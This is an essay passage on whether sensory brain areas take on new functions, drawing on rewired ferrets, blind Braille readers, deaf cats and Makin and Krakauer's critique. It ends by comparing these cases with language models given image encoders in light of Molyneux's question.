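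Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) used a measure of this kind in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* and found no difference in selectivity between cells in the rewired auditory cortex and cells in normal visual cortex. But the layout of the rewired cells was less orderly. In visual cortex, cells that prefer different tilts are arranged around points like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired cortex had 1.1 of these points per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. The new input had also changed the long-range connections within the auditory cortex, making them more like those of visual cortex.

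Responses like these don't show how the animal interprets the signals. According to Georgia State University, many researchers had assumed that activity in the auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound, just as pressing on a closed eye makes a person see light. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how Sur's group tested this by rewiring only one side of ferrets' brains. The ferrets learned to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that reached the normal side. When the researchers then presented a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went the same way as they had for the first light.

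Further surgery confirmed that the ferrets were using the rewired auditory cortex to respond to the light. Destroying the usual visual relay on the rewired side hardly affected their performance. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left them largely unable to respond to the light, though they still responded to sound. The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, but with less acuity than normal.

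This is strong evidence that a region that normally processes sound can guide visual behaviour. The result shows that the ferrets grouped the new light with other lights, but not what seeing it felt like. The rewiring took place before the connections from the thalamus had reached the cortex, and the animals then grew up with it, so later stages of processing in the brain had months to learn to use the unusual signals.

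### Visual cortex in people who cannot see

Sensory substitution provides a new input without surgery. Paul Bach-y-Rita's displays, first described in 1969, converted a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrating points on the user's back. Later devices convert pictures into sound, for instance by scanning from left to right and using pitch for height. Maimon and colleagues cite studies in which trained blind users identified objects, letters and numbers through sound. These tasks activated visual areas that specialise in those categories.

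Amir Amedi and colleagues found an area at the side of the visual cortex that responds when sighted people see or feel objects. It responds much less to the sounds objects make. A dog's bark identifies the dog but gives little information about its shape, so the area seems to process shape rather than object identity in general. In a later experiment, the area also responded to shapes that trained users heard through a substitution device, but not to arbitrary sounds that people had learned to associate with objects. The lack of response to these learned sounds makes it unlikely that the area responds merely because the name of an object comes to mind.

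Braille is the best-known case of touch activating the visual cortex. When blind people read Braille, activity rises even in the primary visual cortex, where visual processing begins. To test whether reading depends on this activity, researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which disrupts a small part of the cortex with magnetic pulses. Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in *Against cortical reorganisation* that TMS over the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors, compared with pulses directed into the air.

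TMS over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than TMS over the area that controls and senses the reading hand. Makin and Krakauer regard this as a warning sign, because an area that had only taken over some of the processing of touch should not matter more than the touch area itself. Later experiments found that TMS over the visual cortex also impairs blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may come from a problem with language instead of touch. TMS can also affect areas connected to the one it targets. The experiment therefore shows that the visual cortex or an area connected to it matters for reading Braille, but not that the primary visual cortex analyses the dots.

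### New functions or existing connections

Many of these findings fit the view that cortical areas specialise in tasks more than in senses. For example, an area that recognises bodies would do so from any input that describes a body's shape. In sighted people, this area responds to pictures of bodies. Makin and Krakauer cite work in which it responded in blind people when they felt models of hands and, after long training, when they heard whole-body shapes through a substitution device.

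They also describe a comparison of activity patterns in a larger part of the visual cortex. For each pair of categories, a decoder predicted from brain activity which category a person was seeing or hearing. Pairs that were easy to separate in blind people listening to sounds tended to be easy to separate in sighted people looking at pictures, and the same was true of hard pairs. Like the nearest-neighbour scores for vision and language models, this shows a similar arrangement of categories. It cannot show that the same neurons represent them, because the two groups are different people.

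Makin and Krakauer go further and argue that cortical reorganisation, in the sense of an area taking on a new function, doesn't occur. They set three conditions for it: the area must receive a new input, it must perform a computation it doesn't perform in ordinary animals, and the change must matter for behaviour. They think the usual examples instead involve existing connections becoming stronger. Sounds can be decoded from the visual cortex of sighted people too, though less well, and sighted people who learn Braille activate an area for written words when they read it with their fingers.

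Their clearest example comes from individual cells in mice. Each whisker has its own patch of cortex, but some cells in neighbouring patches also respond to it. After researchers destroyed one whisker's patch, no additional cells nearby began to respond to that whisker. When they plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on this one, the cells that already responded to it responded more strongly. A map showing only the whisker each patch responded to most strongly could have made it look as if this whisker had taken over neighbouring patches.

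The ferrets are the hardest case for Makin and Krakauer's argument. The input was new, a map of edge orientations appeared, and the animals used the pathway to see. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a light, the behaviour they discuss, doesn't require the orientation map, and that sensory areas may perform similar basic operations on any input. Sur's group made a similar suggestion. However, the ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, which requires more than detecting a light but doesn't require sensitivity to tilt.

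Researchers temporarily switched off an auditory area in cats by cooling it. In hearing cats, this impaired the ability to locate sounds but not lights. In cats deafened soon after birth, it almost eliminated the ability to locate lights on the side opposite the cooled area. Some cells in this area respond to light in hearing cats too, and the area's job is still to locate things, so its connections and computation seem to predate the deafness. But only the deaf cats depend on the area to locate lights. Whether its function changed therefore depends on whether "function" means the kind of computation it performs or what the animal needs it for.

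If Makin and Krakauer are right, these cases are better examples of reuse, because an existing circuit does its usual work with another input. Reorganisation would be more like training that overwrites a network's old features with new ones. But their position is hard to disprove, because whenever an area turns out to handle a new input, one can say that it had the capacity all along. To test this, researchers have to find the same computation in ordinary animals, as they did with the whisker cells, but for most of the human cases they have only scans of large groups of neurons.

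### How this compares with a language model given images

Schwettmann and colleagues chose GPT-J and the BEIT encoder to parallel Molyneux's question because GPT-J had learned only from text and BEIT only from images. Their setup differs from the case of a blind person gaining sight in at least three ways.

Researchers cannot hold a brain's connections fixed the way they froze GPT-J's weights. The ferrets' cortical connections changed as they grew up, and a blind child's brain adapts to blindness long before any surgery. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* reports that people who gained sight after being born blind had unusual links between hearing and vision, which persisted for years alongside the spared visual networks. Biological cases are therefore more like vision-language models whose developers also fine-tuned the language model, except that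 researchers have no earlier copy of a patient's brain for comparison.

The training signal also differs. GPT-J's adapter learned from about three million captioned pictures. The children had no such labels for the test shapes, but in the five days between tests, perhaps 70 waking hours, they could watch their own hands pick things up and turn them over, which gave them matching signals from sight and touch whenever they chose to act. The children also had an easier link to learn, because a corner has much the same geometry by sight and by touch, while the word "horse" looks nothing like a horse. Less direct links can take longer to learn. Most people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one, but *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* found no such effect in the first few months after cataract surgery.

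Molyneux's question asks what happens before any learning. A language model with a trained adapter can describe a new picture immediately, but training the adapter is the kind of learning the question rules out. A child's first test is better compared to a model whose adapter still has random weights, and that model's captions would be unrelated to the picture. The trained model corresponds to the children at their second test, when they could match new shapes because they had learned a general link between touch and sight. Concept cells in the human brain can start responding to a new person's picture and name within a day or two, but this also takes experience.

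Only the chicks recognised something without any paired experience, presumably because the link had already evolved. The closest equivalent in artificial networks would be an encoder and a language model that worked together without training on matched examples. Even the rotation that aligns word directions in vision models with those in language models doesn't qualify, because researchers had to fit it using matching words.
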